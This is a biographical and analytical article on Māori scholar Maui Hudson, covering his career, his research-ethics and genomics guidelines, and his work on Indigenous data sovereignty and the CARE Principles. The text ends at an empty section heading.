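# Maui Hudson: Career, Work and Public Positions

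## Training, career and present posts

Maui Hudson is a professor at the University of Waikato in Hamilton, New Zealand, and directs its Te Kotahi Research Institute, which does research for and with Māori, the country's Indigenous people. He is best known for helping to write ethical guidelines for research with Māori, and for arguing that Indigenous peoples should control data about themselves, their lands and their knowledge. He trained as a physiotherapist, came to research through traditional healing and medical ethics, and became a professor before he had a doctorate.

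*Waikato University celebrates this year’s academic promotions* (University of Waikato, 2025) announced Hudson's promotion on 24 November 2025, as one of eleven new professors. Many biographies are out of date. In mid-2026, the page *Maui Hudson* on the Local Contexts website still listed him as an Associate Professor. Local Contexts is an organisation whose digital labels let communities state where material comes from and how others should use it.

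His other title is almost certainly Director, although his staff profile, the University of Waikato's *Maui Hudson*, is inconsistent. Its heading has "Director", but in the first-person biography underneath he calls himself "Co-Director". The university's list of senior office-holders has him alone in the post, and Freyja's project biography, *Natalie Kusabs*, lists Kusabs, the institute's next most senior figure, as Deputy Director. None of these sources lists a second co-director.

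Hudson gives his iwi (Māori tribes) as Whakatōhea, Ngāruahine and Te Māhurehure. Within an iwi are hapū, or sub-tribes. Several other Māori terms recur in his work. Mātauranga Māori is Māori knowledge, both what people have inherited and what they are still developing. Tikanga are the Māori protocols for acting correctly. A taonga is something precious that carries duties of care, such as an heirloom or a native species, and some people now apply the word to data. Kaupapa Māori research is led by Māori, on Māori terms and for Māori purposes. In his doctoral thesis, *Cultural Reciprocity in Deep Knowledge Co-Production*, Hudson (2026) holds that researchers doing this work may question and challenge what participants say, provided they do it in a way that leaves people's mana (their authority and standing) intact.

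### From physiotherapy to research ethics

Most of what is public about Hudson's early career comes from the opening pages of that thesis, so it is his own account, written long afterwards. He thinks sport probably led him to physiotherapy, which he studied at the Auckland Institute of Technology (AIT), now Auckland University of Technology (AUT). School had put him off learning the Māori language, which he took as an elective and spent most of the class watching videos with relief teachers. In his last year, he went to a workshop on the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. There he met Moana Jackson, a Māori lawyer, and it is the first time he remembers talking about the Treaty or decolonisation.

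After his degree he took a course with Te Ataarangi, a Māori language programme, and then spent three years abroad, working as a physiotherapist in Sault Ste. Marie, Michigan, on the Canadian border, and afterwards in England. He notes that he had nothing to do with the First Nations community in Sault Ste. Marie. He came home for what he intended as a holiday, found Māori language and culture in the middle of a revival, and stayed. For a year he spent twenty hours a week in a language class in Ōpotiki and another twenty treating patients at Whakatāne Hospital and around the eastern Bay of Plenty.

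He then moved to Auckland to continue learning the language. He also worked there supporting Māori physiotherapy students and helped set up Taeora Tinana, a network for Māori physiotherapists. The Te Ataarangi classes were for second-chance learners, but the tutors, Hine Taumaunu and Hohepa Delamere, let him sit in unofficially. Both were practising healers and taught healing along with the language.

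Those classes seem to have shaped him more than his degree did. The healers knew far more than he had expected, and watching them work made him rethink assumptions from his clinical training. They were also curious about other kinds of knowledge, which he attributes to confidence in their own. They treated patients of any background and shared what they knew freely, except where it might harm someone. Much of his later work similarly assumes that Māori knowledge is useful well beyond Māori communities and can be used alongside science without being absorbed into it.

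After three years he had to choose between an apprenticeship with the healers and a return to university. He says he chose university because of how healthcare was funded. The health system paid physiotherapists and doctors but not healers. Funders at the time wanted "evidence-based practice", and they counted only research as evidence, not the results that healers' patients could see for themselves. Healers would therefore stay unfunded until somebody studied their methods, and any such study needed approval from an ethics committee, so Hudson enrolled in healthcare ethics.

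Studying ethics was a rather indirect way to get healers paid, since ethics approval allows a study to start but doesn't show whether the treatment works. Hudson says he also chose it because it was one of the few non-clinical postgraduate courses open to a physiotherapist. The choice led him to join a Health and Disability Ethics Committee, one of the bodies that review health research in New Zealand, where he assessed applications. That experience gave him the topic of his master's thesis, Māori views of the ethical review of health research, which he finished at AUT in 2004.

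His first research job, which he does not date, was a Māori development role at the Institute of Environmental Science and Research (ESR), which is government-owned and works in forensic science and public health. The publications listed in *Māui Hudson*, his entry in the Kōmako bibliography of Māori writers, show some of the range of his work. In 2007 he published on whakapapa (genealogy) as a possible foundation for genetic research, and in 2008, with four colleagues, on how Māori cultural values affect forensic practice. He also returned to the subject of healers, co-writing a 2008 ESR report on the future of rongoā Māori (traditional healing) and another in 2012 on healing and "wellness outcomes", which is close to his original question. The Conversation's note on his career gives the same sequence of physiotherapy, language, healers and ethics.

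The date of Hudson's move to Waikato is not public, but he was there by 28 October 2011, when RNZ's *Indigenous research centre opens at Waikato* (2011) quoted him as deputy director of the new Te Kotahi institute. He became director in 2020, but did not go straight from one post to the other. By July 2016 the institute had another deputy, Jenny Lee-Morgan, and by that November Hudson was an Associate Professor with a staff page in the Faculty of Māori and Indigenous Studies. He was still in the faculty in 2019, according to a speaker's biography from the REACT Congress.

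### Te Kotahi Research Institute

The institute is named after Sir Robert Te Kotahi Mahuta, who became founding director of the university's first centre for Māori studies in 1972. The idea for the institute came from Te Rōpū Manukura, a body through which the region's iwi advise the university. According to RNZ, the opening resulted from two years of discussions led by Te Rōpū Manukura and Linda Tuhiwai Smith, the education scholar who wrote *Decolonizing Methodologies* (1999), a founding text on Indigenous research.

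Sources differ by a year on when Te Kotahi Research Institute was founded. The timeline in the institute's *Our vision* gives 2010, with Smith as the first director. The University of Waikato's *Board of Directors* gives 2011 and lists Apirana Mahuika as chairman from then until his death in February 2015. The same page has a tribute to a founding director who died in December 2010, so the institute was probably formally established some months before it began operating. Leonie Pihama, an education researcher, succeeded Smith in 2015. The university moved the institute into the office of its Deputy Vice-Chancellor Māori in 2018, and Hudson took over as director in 2020.

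Te Kotahi Research Institute does research, consultancy and training, and supervises postgraduate students, often with other universities, government research institutes and Māori organisations. Its consultancy has included reviewing how a breast cancer register and a cerebral palsy register handle Māori data, and drafting an ethical framework for Te Pūkenga, the national polytechnic.

The research topics at Te Kotahi Research Institute have changed with its director. A brochure produced under Pihama features projects on the benefits of kapa haka (Māori performing arts), child-rearing, family violence and care for people with trauma. Many of the current projects are on trade, seaweed, yeast and fish cells. The institute's timeline lists the same purpose, supporting iwi development, under all three directors, but adds the word "interdisciplinary" under Hudson. He had used that word in 2011,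 when he told RNZ that the centre would bring scientists, management researchers and educationalists together on work that suited iwi.

### Service to Whakatōhea

From 2012 to 2024 Hudson represented his hapū, Ngāi Tamahaua, on the Whakatōhea Māori Trust Board. Whakatōhea is an iwi whose home is around Ōpotiki, in the eastern Bay of Plenty. He was also one of the iwi's negotiators for its Treaty settlement, the agreement by which the Crown (in effect the New Zealand state) acknowledges and redresses historical wrongs, including the confiscation of Whakatōhea land in the 1860s. Hudson calls his part in the settlement a privilege he will never forget. The iwi now has a new post-settlement governing body, Te Tāwharau o Te Whakatōhea.

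In 2016 Hudson was also a director of Te Pou Oranga o Whakatōhea and of Eastern Seafarms, a marine farming company, and he sat on the Māori advisory group for a regional economic development strategy.

Hudson's work on the trust board overlapped with his research. While on the board he arranged for Whakatōhea to take part in local, national and international projects, including some of his own. One was the Moana Project, a study of coastal oceans led by the national weather service, MetService. Te Kotahi ran its strand on Māori knowledge, with the trust board as partner. Hudson describes himself as an insider in this community, which Kaupapa Māori research treats as a strength because it puts the community close to the decisions. It also means that over twelve years he was at times both the researcher and a representative of the people taking part. He writes that the chance to do both was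 not lost on him.

### Advisory roles, present and past

His most prominent current outside post is at Local Contexts, where he is a founding member of the council and a strategic adviser. In his thesis he calls himself a co-director of the organisation. He is also a Global Fellow at New York University's Engelberg Center, whose page *Māui Hudson (Whakatōhea)* lists him as co-director of both Local Contexts and ENRICH, a hub for equity in Indigenous research and innovation. That page either predates his promotion or has not been updated since. He is a founding member of two networks that campaign for Indigenous control of data, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA) and, within New Zealand, Te Mana Raraunga. He is also on the steering group of an Australian project on research with Indigenous medicines.

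Hudson is co-principal investigator of FREYJA, a project led by the University of Iceland and funded by the Wellcome Trust. It concerns ancient environmental DNA, the genetic traces that long-dead organisms leave in places such as soil and sediment, and what scientists who collect it owe to the people who live there. He leads FREYJA's *Collaborative Research & Community Engagement* working group. The plan is to draw up a framework for reciprocity with Indigenous and local participants, then have scientists on AEGIS, a separate ancient-DNA project, try it out.

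Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open copyright licences, probably does not belong in a list of Hudson's posts, though it is sometimes included. The biography in Creative Commons' *Maui Hudson (Whakatōhea)* lists his Local Contexts titles but no post at Creative Commons.

His other roles appear to have ended, or at least have no recent record. In 2019 he was on the senior leadership team of Genomics Aotearoa, a national genomics research body, and was co-convener of SING Aotearoa, a genomics training programme for Indigenous people. In 2021 he held one of ENRICH's Global Chairs, which paid for three months of network-building. He was also a principal investigator at Te Pūnaha Matatini, a national centre for research on complex systems. Te Pūnaha Matatini's *Māui Hudson* is undated, but it lists him as both director of Te Kotahi and a member of the trust board, which places it between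 2020 and 2024.

### Grants

His largest current grant is NZ$14.9 million over five years for Tauhokohoko, a programme on Indigenous trade. The money comes from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, the government's main research funder. The programme's hypothesis is that mana motuhake, or autonomy, increases trade by Indigenous peoples and the wellbeing that comes from it. One team works on trade policy and law, another on measuring Indigenous trade, and a third on helping Indigenous entrepreneurs.

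According to the University of Waikato's *Current projects*, the programme's science leader is Nanaia Mahuta, a former foreign minister, and Hudson leads on Māori knowledge and data sovereignty. The grants list on his University of Waikato profile describes the programme as a five-year project but dates it from October 2025 to September 2028, which is three years. If a five-year programme ends in September 2028, it would have begun in October 2023, so the entry may record a later contract within it, though this is a guess.

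In his other current projects, scientists lead the programme and Hudson leads one "research aim" within it, usually on what Māori think of the technology and how they should share in the benefits. He does this for a Plant and Food Research project on growing fish cells for seafood, which runs from 2024 to 2029, a Victoria University of Wellington project to find wild yeasts for making non-alcoholic beer and wine, and a project at Waikato's own marine field station to turn compounds from seaweed into crop protection. The role gives him some influence because it gets Māori questions into laboratories early, but others set the scientific agenda.

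The grants that have ended include two from Science for Technological Innovation, a government research programme. One funded work on verifying where data comes from (2021 to 2023), and the other funded work on intellectual property (2022 to 2024). Tikanga in Technology, which covered Māori approaches to data systems, ran at the institute from October 2020 to September 2024.

### The doctorate

Hudson wrote his PhD late and in an unusual form, as a PhD by publication. The thesis gathers twelve papers and other outputs from about a decade of joint projects and assesses each against a framework of his own. His first supervisors were Linda Tuhiwai Smith and Vince Diaz, and Sarah-Jane Tiakiwai and Stephanie Carroll later took over. Smith and Tiakiwai had been publishing with him since at least 2010, and he and Carroll both helped to write the CARE Principles, four principles for governing Indigenous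 data. Tiakiwai is now the Deputy Vice-Chancellor Māori, and the institute Hudson directs is part of her office.

The university's repository has catalogued his thesis, *Cultural reciprocity in deep knowledge co-production* (2026), as a "thesis with publication". Universities normally catalogue a thesis after the examiners have finished, which suggests that he has passed. It is less clear whether he has the degree. In his profile he says only that he has "just submitted" the thesis, and he is not one of the two PhD graduates from his faculty listed in the University of Waikato's *Graduation* (2026), the programme for the ceremony on 14 April.

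## Guidelines for research ethics and genomics

Hudson's longest-held position, which dates back to his master's thesis, is that research involving Māori should be judged by Māori ethical concepts as well as by standard bioethics. Since 2010 he has co-written a series of guidelines meant to help ethics committees apply this principle. The first covers research in general, and later ones cover genomics (the study of groups of genes and how they interact with the environment), tissue banks, native species and intellectual property.

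### Four questions for a researcher

The work began with Pūtaiora, an informal network of Māori who sat on ethics committees. Like any other member, they applied the official principles of ethical review, but their communities also expected them to be kaitiaki, or guardians, of Māori interests, and they wanted clearer guidance on how to do that. Five of them formed a writing group with very little money: Hudson, Moe Milne, Paul Reynolds, Khyla Russell and Barry Smith. For background they had *Māori Research Ethics*, a literature review by Atatoa-Carr, Hudson and colleagues. The National Ethics Advisory Committee, which commissioned the review, didn't publish it until 2012, two years after the guidelines it was supposed to inform.

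*Te Ara Tika* (2010), by Hudson, Milne and colleagues, sets out a framework based on four concepts. Each concept comes with three levels of expected behaviour and a question that a community can ask a researcher.

| Concept | Question | Minimum standard | Good practice | Best practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whakapapa (relationships) | What was the genesis of this project? | Researchers consult Māori | Engagement brings Māori tangible benefits | Māori act as kaitiaki and help govern the project |
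| Tika (research design) | How will it be done correctly? | Mainstream research that protects Māori participants | Māori help design and analyse the study | Kaupapa Māori research |
| Manaakitanga (cultural and social responsibility) | Who will ensure respect is maintained? | Dignity, privacy and access to advice | Māori protocols and family support | Conduct that also respects spiritual integrity |
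| Mana (justice and equity) | Who has control over the project? | Informed individuals choose whether to take part | Local iwi and hapū help decide | Māori share control, including over data |

Committees should expect a project to meet the minimum standard before they consider approving it. The higher levels are encouraged but not required, so a routine drug trial doesn't have to become kaupapa Māori research. Hudson and colleagues admit in their glossary that the English glosses are narrower than the Māori words. Tika, for instance, ordinarily means what is right or good in a situation.

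Autonomy and informed consent, which are central to Western bioethics, are not among the framework's four concepts. They come under mana, where the minimum standard includes individual consent and the next level adds the consent of iwi and hapū. Hudson explains that the four concepts came from practical questions that communities could ask. These questions matched the official principles that people tend to assess collectively, such as justice, equity and social responsibility. Because individuals give consent, it was placed within the framework rather than at its base.

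A genetic study of a few volunteers can stigmatise a whole community, including people who never agreed to take part. For research on human tissue or genes, Hudson and colleagues therefore require two consents. An appropriate community body decides whether the study should go ahead, and then each person decides whether to join. The community can't consent on anyone's behalf, and a study it turns down can't go ahead even if individuals want to take part. This veto is probably the most contestable part of the framework, since a family with a rare inherited disease may want the research much more than its iwi does. The guidelines include a checklist for judging whether researchers consulted the right body, but it won't settle a real dispute over who has the mandate to speak for the community.

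In 2010 the Health Research Council, a government funder, published the framework and appended it to its guidelines on health research involving Māori, which applicants to the Health and Disability Ethics Committees had to read. In 2019, by Hudson's account, the National Ethics Advisory Committee adopted the framework's four principles alongside those of bioethics in its *National Ethical Standards for Health and Disability Research and Quality Improvement*. The University of Auckland's medical faculty also recommends the framework to its researchers. Adoption was probably easier because the writing group had cross-referenced most of the framework's concepts to the Ministry of Health's existing standard, so committees could use it without discarding what they already had. These adoptions show what committees are supposed to consider, but not how many projects have changed as a result.

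### Genomics and tissue banks

The 2010 guidelines treated genetics as especially sensitive because of its connection with whakapapa. They listed uses that need explicit consent, including storing tissue in tissue banks, sending it overseas and using it in future research. But Hudson and others acknowledged in *Key informant views on biobanking and genomic research with Māori* (2016) that the guidelines had little practical advice for people running genetic studies. Māori were agreeing to give tissue despite this lack of advice.

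A three-year project followed, which Hudson et al. (2016) date to 2012–2015. The team consulted five iwi, Māori health workers and researchers, and non-Māori scientists and biobank managers. Most of the Māori participants didn't understand the language of genomics, but according to Hudson they could use Māori concepts to make sense of it and identify the ethical issues. Two sets of guidelines came out in October 2016. *Te Mata Ira* (Hudson, Beaton et al., 2016) covers genomic research, and *He Tangata Kei Tua* (Hudson, Beaton et al., 2016) covers biobanks, which store tissue and health information for research.

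Both base their argument on whakapapa. A person's DNA embodies whakapapa, so the DNA, the tissue it comes from and the data that represent it are all taonga. A taonga is also tapu (sacred or restricted), so someone must actively protect it. Giving tissue to a researcher is therefore a tākoha, a gift with conditions attached. The researcher becomes responsible for looking after the tissue but does not own it.

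Consent is difficult for biobanks because they keep samples for research that nobody has thought of yet, so donors can't know what they are agreeing to. Hudson calls this "an informed consent to be uninformed". In effect, the donor delegates the decision to the biobank, which then needs principles for making it. The title of the biobanking guidelines comes from a proverb usually translated as "beyond the tattooed face is another, one with clear skin" and taken as a prophecy of the arrival of Europeans. The proverb mentions the soot in tattooing ink, which Hudson and colleagues read as the ink on a consent form. They use the proverb to raise the question of who makes the decisions after the donor has signed.

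This part of the argument should apply even to someone who doesn't regard DNA as sacred, because anyone who signs a broad consent form leaves later decisions to somebody else.

The guidelines offer three principles for making those decisions. The first is the level of comfort donors and communities have with the research. The second is the level of control they keep over their samples, which tends to fall once donors sign the consent form. The third is the level of integrity in the systems around the research, such as funders, ethics committees and the biobank.

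Suppose a biobank holds tumour tissue from Māori patients who agreed years ago to storage and unspecified future research. An overseas university asks for samples to sequence for a cancer study. The biobank would first check whether the donors explicitly agreed to genetic studies and to sending tissue overseas. If not, it should ask them. Even if they did agree, it would still have to decide whether to send the samples, because none of the donors knew about this study.

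At this point the biobank would bring in a kaitiaki, whose role in *He Tangata Kei Tua* is to support decisions as requests for samples arrive. To assess comfort, they would ask whether donors have been getting updates and would see the study as within the spirit of their gift. To assess control, they would ask whether donors can still withdraw and whether anyone can track the samples once they leave the country. To assess integrity, they would look at the university's approvals and how open it is about its work. The biobank could then refuse the request or write conditions into the transfer agreement, as an Aboriginal committee did for a study of rheumatic heart disease.

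Researchers have to return something when a study ends. A kaumātua (elder) from Ngāti Whātua compared this to the Māori Battalion in the Second World War. Its elders accepted that the dead might be buried overseas, but asked the survivors to bring home something belonging to each man so that his family could grieve. Even if researchers cannot return tissue, they can return results.

Hudson and colleagues allow broad, less specific consent where the biobank has stronger governance or keeps going back to donors. They cite a hospital in Hawaii that asks patients before surgery only for permission to store their tissue. The hospital waits six months, until patients are less distracted, before asking to use the tissue in research.

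### Native species, intellectual property and training

*Te Nohonga Kaitiaki* (Hudson, Thompson and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to taonga species. These species have no individual donor to ask, so nearly everything depends on the relationship between researchers and the species' kaitiaki. The guidelines include advice on whom to approach and a checklist for approaching them, according to Genomics Aotearoa's *Te Nohonga Kaitiaki* page. Genomics Aotearoa states in *Guidelines for Māori genomic research* that all its projects must "take account of" *Te Nohonga Kaitiaki* from the start of planning, which is a weaker duty than following it.

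*Te Ara Tika* warned about researchers claiming intellectual property in traditional plants, and said that patents should never affect traditional uses. Hudson later wrote *He Tohu Ārahi* (2024), guidelines on protecting cultural intellectual property in research and innovation, with KatieLee Riddle, Natalie Kusabs and Rogena Sterling.

Guidelines like these depend on Māori who can understand and challenge a sequencing proposal, so the *Te Mata Ira* team helped develop the SING Aotearoa training programme. By 2024 the programme had run for eight years, and the wider group of SING programmes had held Indigenous genomics conferences in 2020 and 2024.

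### The dispute over open genomic data

*Toward unrestricted use of public genomic data*, published in *Science* in 2019 by fifty scientists, argued that anyone should be able to use public genomic data without conditions. Amann, Baichoo and colleagues were mainly objecting to other scientists, some of whose laboratories demanded that outsiders ask permission even to use data that were already public. Those laboratories relied on a 2003 agreement reached in Fort Lauderdale, under which laboratories were expected to release sequences immediately, but users were expected to respect the laboratories' interest in publishing first.

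Amann and colleagues thought such restrictions slowed discovery and reduced the value of data. They also thought wider sharing would help scientists in poorer countries, who often can't afford to generate data themselves. They exempted sensitive human data, but expected this to be much less of an obstacle in future if researchers told participants beforehand that their data would be used as openly as possible and got their explicit consent. They wanted public data protected from new restrictions under the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, which some negotiators wanted to extend to sequence data.

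Hudson and thirty co-authors, including Garrison, replied in *Nature Reviews Genetics* with *Rights, interests and expectations* (2020). They argued that unrestricted access removes researchers' need to keep talking to the community, which then loses its chance to prevent harm or negotiate a share of the benefits, including commercial ones. The harm can be serious, since ancestry research can affect claims to identity and land. They also argued that openness could alienate Indigenous communities from research, which would leave genomic datasets as unrepresentative as before.

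They wanted Indigenous communities to choose between open and controlled access to their data, and did not ask for all of it to be closed. They also wanted information about origins to stay attached to the data, and communities to receive credit and a share of any benefits. Controlled access is already normal for some data. Researchers have to apply to use UK Biobank, for example. In a New Zealand study of mānuka, a company representing Ngāti Porou approved the use of plants from the iwi's ancestral area, and the researchers put the data in a controlled repository.

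To some extent the two papers address different problems. Amann and colleagues worried about laboratories hoarding data, and Hudson and colleagues about communities that the Fort Lauderdale agreement doesn't mention. They disagree mainly over who can authorise release. Amann and colleagues treat ethics approval as sufficient. Hudson and colleagues reply that ethics committees mostly lack Indigenous members and shouldn't be the only judges. Asking people to consent in advance to maximum openness also looks a lot like the uninformed consent that Hudson objects to in biobanks. But he and his co-authors say little about the delay that case-by-case approval would cause, and neither paper quantifies the harms it warns of.

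Hudson and colleagues' paper has 203 citations in the Scopus database. Hudson says it has had "some limited influence" on how people govern genomic data.

### Gene editing

These ideas apply differently to gene editing because it changes the organism. Māori often discuss this in terms of mauri, or life essence, which the 2016 guidelines connect with an organism's genetic or biological integrity. Hudson, Mead and colleagues (2019) examined Māori views of the technology in *Indigenous Perspectives and Gene Editing in Aotearoa New Zealand*, and the New Zealand Association of Science Educators (2020) summarised the findings for teachers.

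Most participants believed that gene editing changes an organism's mauri, although their views varied with the nature and size of the change. Some elders were more concerned than others. Participants disagreed about whether it matters if a species is a taonga or an introduced or commercial one. All said that the Treaty of Waitangi acknowledges Māori rights to taonga species, and some regarded every species as a taonga. They wanted Māori to have a say over introduced and commercial species as well as taonga, so a law that gave Māori a voice only over native species would not give them all they asked for.

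### Criticism and recent work

Critics include Karaitiana Taiuru, whose *Introduction to Māori Cultural Considerations with Genetics* reviews the existing guidance on genomics and biobanks and argues that Māori need new guidelines. Like Hudson, Taiuru holds that tikanga applies to genomic research, and bases the case on its direct relationship with Māori cosmology.

The 2010 framework was still in circulation in March 2026, the date of a Health Research Council of New Zealand file, *Te Ara Tika* (2026), that reproduces its diagram under the original publication number. Hudson's newer work is more about what communities receive in return. The University of Waikato's *Publications* page lists a 2025 paper he co-wrote on access to genetic sequence data, control over it and what users would pay for it. It also lists *He rangahau tauutuutu*, a framework for reciprocity in research that he published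 in 2026 with M. Manukau, Kusabs and Nanaia Mahuta.

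## Work on Indigenous control of data

Hudson's second main position is that Indigenous peoples hold collective rights in data about themselves, and that neither privacy law nor open-data policy protects those rights. This claim is usually called Indigenous data sovereignty, or Māori data sovereignty in New Zealand. He has developed it almost entirely with others, mainly Tahu Kukutai, Stephanie Russo Carroll and Jane Anderson.

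Privacy law mostly protects identifiable individuals. Once an agency removes the names from a dataset, most of those protections no longer apply, but people can still use the data to harm a group. If a table with no names shows that members of one iwi go to prison more often than their neighbours, an employer could still hold that against any member of the iwi. Individual consent doesn't solve this, for the same reason it falls short in genetic research.

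Carroll, Garba and colleagues point out in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2020) that research institutions used to treat data as belonging to the researcher but, under open-data policies, now expect publicly funded researchers to share it. The group that the data describe has had no say under either arrangement.

Hudson and his co-authors also complain that Indigenous communities can't get usable data about themselves, because governments and other outside institutions hold most of it. His support for Indigenous control of data doesn't mean he opposes collecting it.

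### Te Mana Raraunga and data as taonga

Kukutai is a demographer at the University of Waikato and, like Hudson, a founding member of Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network. She co-edited the 2016 book that Hudson considers seminal for the international movement. Te Mana Raraunga makes submissions on policies and laws, runs workshops and publishes tools. It held a members' meeting in 2025.

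The network's central demand is that Māori should govern Māori data. In July 2017, Kukutai, Hudson and Donna Cormack made the case for Māori data sovereignty to government officials in Wellington. The next year, in a submission on the Statistics Act, Te Mana Raraunga (2018) asked for Māori governance of Māori data throughout the official statistics system, including a part in deciding how agencies collect and use it.

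The network's definition of "Māori data", which appears in the Tertiary Education Commission's *The principles of Māori data sovereignty*, covers any digital or digitisable information about or from Māori people, language, culture, resources or environments. This is broad enough that a regional council's river pollution readings could be Māori data, along with much of the census.

The network also began to argue that "data is a taonga". This is a stronger claim because the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi promises chiefs continuing authority over their taonga. If data is taonga, the Crown arguably has a duty to protect the chiefs' authority over it too.

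Hudson and others examined how widely the claim applied, through workshops at the network's meetings and a 2016 opinion from the law firm Kahui Legal. The lawyers drew on the Waitangi Tribunal's reports on other kinds of taonga. The Tribunal hears claims that the Crown has breached the Treaty. The lawyers suggested a spectrum, with some types of data close to taonga and others not taonga.

Te Kuru Dewes, a student Hudson supervised, then interviewed Māori stakeholders, who broadly agreed with the lawyers. They judged a dataset by its provenance, opportunity and utility. For a conference talk, Hudson (2018) turned these criteria into three questions: whether the dataset comes from a significant source, whether it can support what Māori want for their people or land, and whether it has multiple uses.

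Admitting that some data isn't taonga narrows the slogan considerably and probably makes it easier to defend. But the three questions produce some odd results, because two of them are about usefulness. A list of school enrolments might qualify if an iwi could use it to plan a school, while an old recording with one ceremonial use would have to qualify mostly on the basis of its source. The answers could also change whenever somebody finds a new use for the data. An agency couldn't reliably work them out alone, which may be why Hudson says it must make the assessment with its iwi or Māori Treaty partners.

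### The Te Mana o te Raraunga model

Another student, Tiriana Anderson, asked tohunga (experts in traditional knowledge) how they decide whether to share what they know. Tohunga look after knowledge that benefits the whole community but that not everyone can maintain, and they pass it on to people who will use it responsibly. Much of this knowledge is now in print, but tohunga still hold back its deeper levels.

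*He Matapihi ki te Mana Raraunga*, by Hudson, Anderson and colleagues, draws ten Māori concepts from these interviews and groups them under the nature of the data, the nature of the use and the nature of the user to form the Te Mana o te Raraunga model. The tohunga checked the model and became co-authors of the chapter. Unlike an open licence, which gives everyone the same permission in advance, the model bases the decision to share on who is asking and why, as well as on what the data contain.

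Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, soon put the model to use. The agency runs the Integrated Data Infrastructure, a research database that links people's records across government, including the census. Government agencies gathered most of these records in their own work, and much of the data about Māori was collected without their full and informed consent. Researchers must apply for access. Stats NZ already assessed applications against the Five Safes, a checklist covering people, projects, settings, data and outputs. In 2018 it worked with Hudson to add a Māori framework, Ngā Tikanga Paihere.

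Stats NZ's *Ngā Tikanga Paihere* (2020) credits the underlying tikanga model to Hudson and Polly Atatoa Carr, a Waikato colleague, while Hudson traces it to the students' interviews. Both accounts may be partly right, since he and Atatoa Carr had written a set of questions about data agreements in 2017.

In a presentation on the draft framework, Hudson (2019) paired the ten concepts with the Five Safes:

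| Five Safes | Māori concepts | What they bring in |
|---|---|---|
| People | Pūkenga (expertise), whakapapa (relationships) | Experience with Māori topics, and existing ties to the communities the data come from |
| Projects | Pono (being true to Māori principles), tika (doing what is right) | Accountability to those communities, and value for Māori |
| Settings | Kaitiaki (guardians), wānanga (places of learning) | Guardianship, and institutional policies that support culturally appropriate use |
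| Data | Wairua (spirit), mauri (life force) | Application and originality |
| Outputs | Tapu (restricted), noa (unrestricted) | Sensitivity and accessibility |

The draft came with a scoring system. An economist with no Māori contacts might want to study reoffending among young Māori. She would probably pass the Five Safes, which cover whether she is trustworthy, whether her purpose is in the public interest and whether the data will stay secure. Under the draft, she would lose two of the four points for "safe people" because those two are for relationships. She could also lose three of the six points for "safe projects" if she didn't explain how she would be accountable to the communities concerned.

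According to Stats NZ's 2020 guidelines, reviewers use the framework to find gaps in an application and then recommend how to fill them. The framework applies in full to research directly about Māori groups, and reviewers also use it for research on other marginalised groups that data use could harm. Stats NZ says it does not necessarily restrict research on sensitive subjects.

The reviewers recommend approval to the Government Statistician, who is a Crown official. Māori concepts therefore shape the assessment without giving Māori control over the result, which is less than Te Mana Raraunga asked for in 2018. Still, officials consult the framework when deciding who gets access to data, which is true of few statements of principle. Hudson doesn't say how many applications reviewers have refused or sent back on these grounds, which would show how much difference the framework makes.

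#### The World Economic Forum version

The model reached a wider audience through the World Economic Forum's *Advancing Data Equity* (2024), a framework for organisations to check whether they use data fairly. Hudson is a member of the council that wrote it. The framework's ten characteristics are grouped under data, purpose and people, which match the model's data, use and user, but they have English names such as "sensitivity", "accessibility" and "expertise" instead of the model's Māori terms.

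Hudson notes that some people would call this appropriation of Indigenous knowledge. He replies that a global document had to be in English and that the report acknowledges its source. He regards the result as braiding, or combining ideas from different traditions, to inform a global audience.

The acknowledgement appears prominently in the executive summary, which names the model, calls it Māori and explains that it describes how traditional knowledge-keepers decide what to share. A charge of theft would be hard to support, particularly as Hudson helped write both versions and had been using some of the English labels alongside the Māori words since at least 2019.

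A better complaint is that tapu loses its meaning. The Stats NZ guidelines describe tapu as a restriction that comes from the gods. The World Economic Forum's framework lists both commercial and cultural sensitivity among its issues, so a company could apply it to trade secrets without ever encountering the older idea. Hudson also doesn't say in his reply whether the tohunga whose reasoning the model records were happy with the change.

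### The CARE Principles

Carroll works at the University of Arizona, in its public health college and its Native Nations Institute. She and Hudson led the workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, that drafted the CARE Principles. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *Overview of the CARE Principles* dates the workshop to 8 November 2018, and Carroll and colleagues also give the year as 2018. Hudson's thesis gives 2017, which is almost certainly a mistake. It may come from the fact that the group behind the workshop, part of the international Research Data Alliance, formed that year.

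The workshop was partly a response to the FAIR Principles of 2016, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (easy to combine with other data) and reusable. The organisers compared Indigenous and mainstream frameworks, including FAIR, the Open Data Charter and Te Mana Raraunga's principles. Participants concluded that the mainstream frameworks covered the data themselves well enough, but that the Indigenous ones focused more on people and purposes. They left the technical side to FAIR and wrote four principles about people and purposes.

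Collective benefit means that data should help Indigenous peoples, for instance by letting them reuse it or evaluate the services they receive. Authority to control means that Indigenous peoples set the rules for their data and take part in decisions about data that other institutions hold. Responsibility means that anyone who works with the data should maintain respectful relationships with Indigenous peoples and help communities build their own data skills. Ethics requires that Indigenous people themselves assess the benefits, harms and possible future uses.

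A survey of fish in an iwi's harbour could fully meet the FAIR Principles, with a permanent catalogue entry, a standard format and a free licence. Someone applying CARE would also ask whether the iwi agreed to publication, whether it can use the survey for its own planning, and whether a map of the best fishing grounds would lead outsiders to overfish them.

The FAIR and CARE principles are compatible up to a point. FAIR doesn't strictly require open data, since a repository can limit access to people it has authorised. Carroll and colleagues want institutions to follow both, and the campaign's slogan is "Be FAIR and CARE". Reuse causes more friction, because a scientist planning to build on a dataset wants to know that it will still be available next year, and a community with authority over it might later withdraw access.

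GIDA has had a lot of success promoting the CARE principles to institutions. Hudson lists eleven documents that include them, such as UNESCO's recommendation on open science and a decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity. But he also writes that the principles "will remain an example of virtue signalling until they directly impact" how groups decide to collect, store and use data.

By that test, the CARE principles had made little progress by 2026. Hudson's evidence is nearly all policy documents and papers about implementation. Some GIDA members are working with publishers and data repositories, and others are developing criteria that would make the principles more like rules. But he doesn't name a dataset that anyone has withheld, returned or handled differently because of CARE. Such cases may well exist, but his summary would have been the natural place to mention them. Ngā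 Tikanga Paihere is less well known, but there is a better case that it affects actual decisions.

### Twelve rights in data

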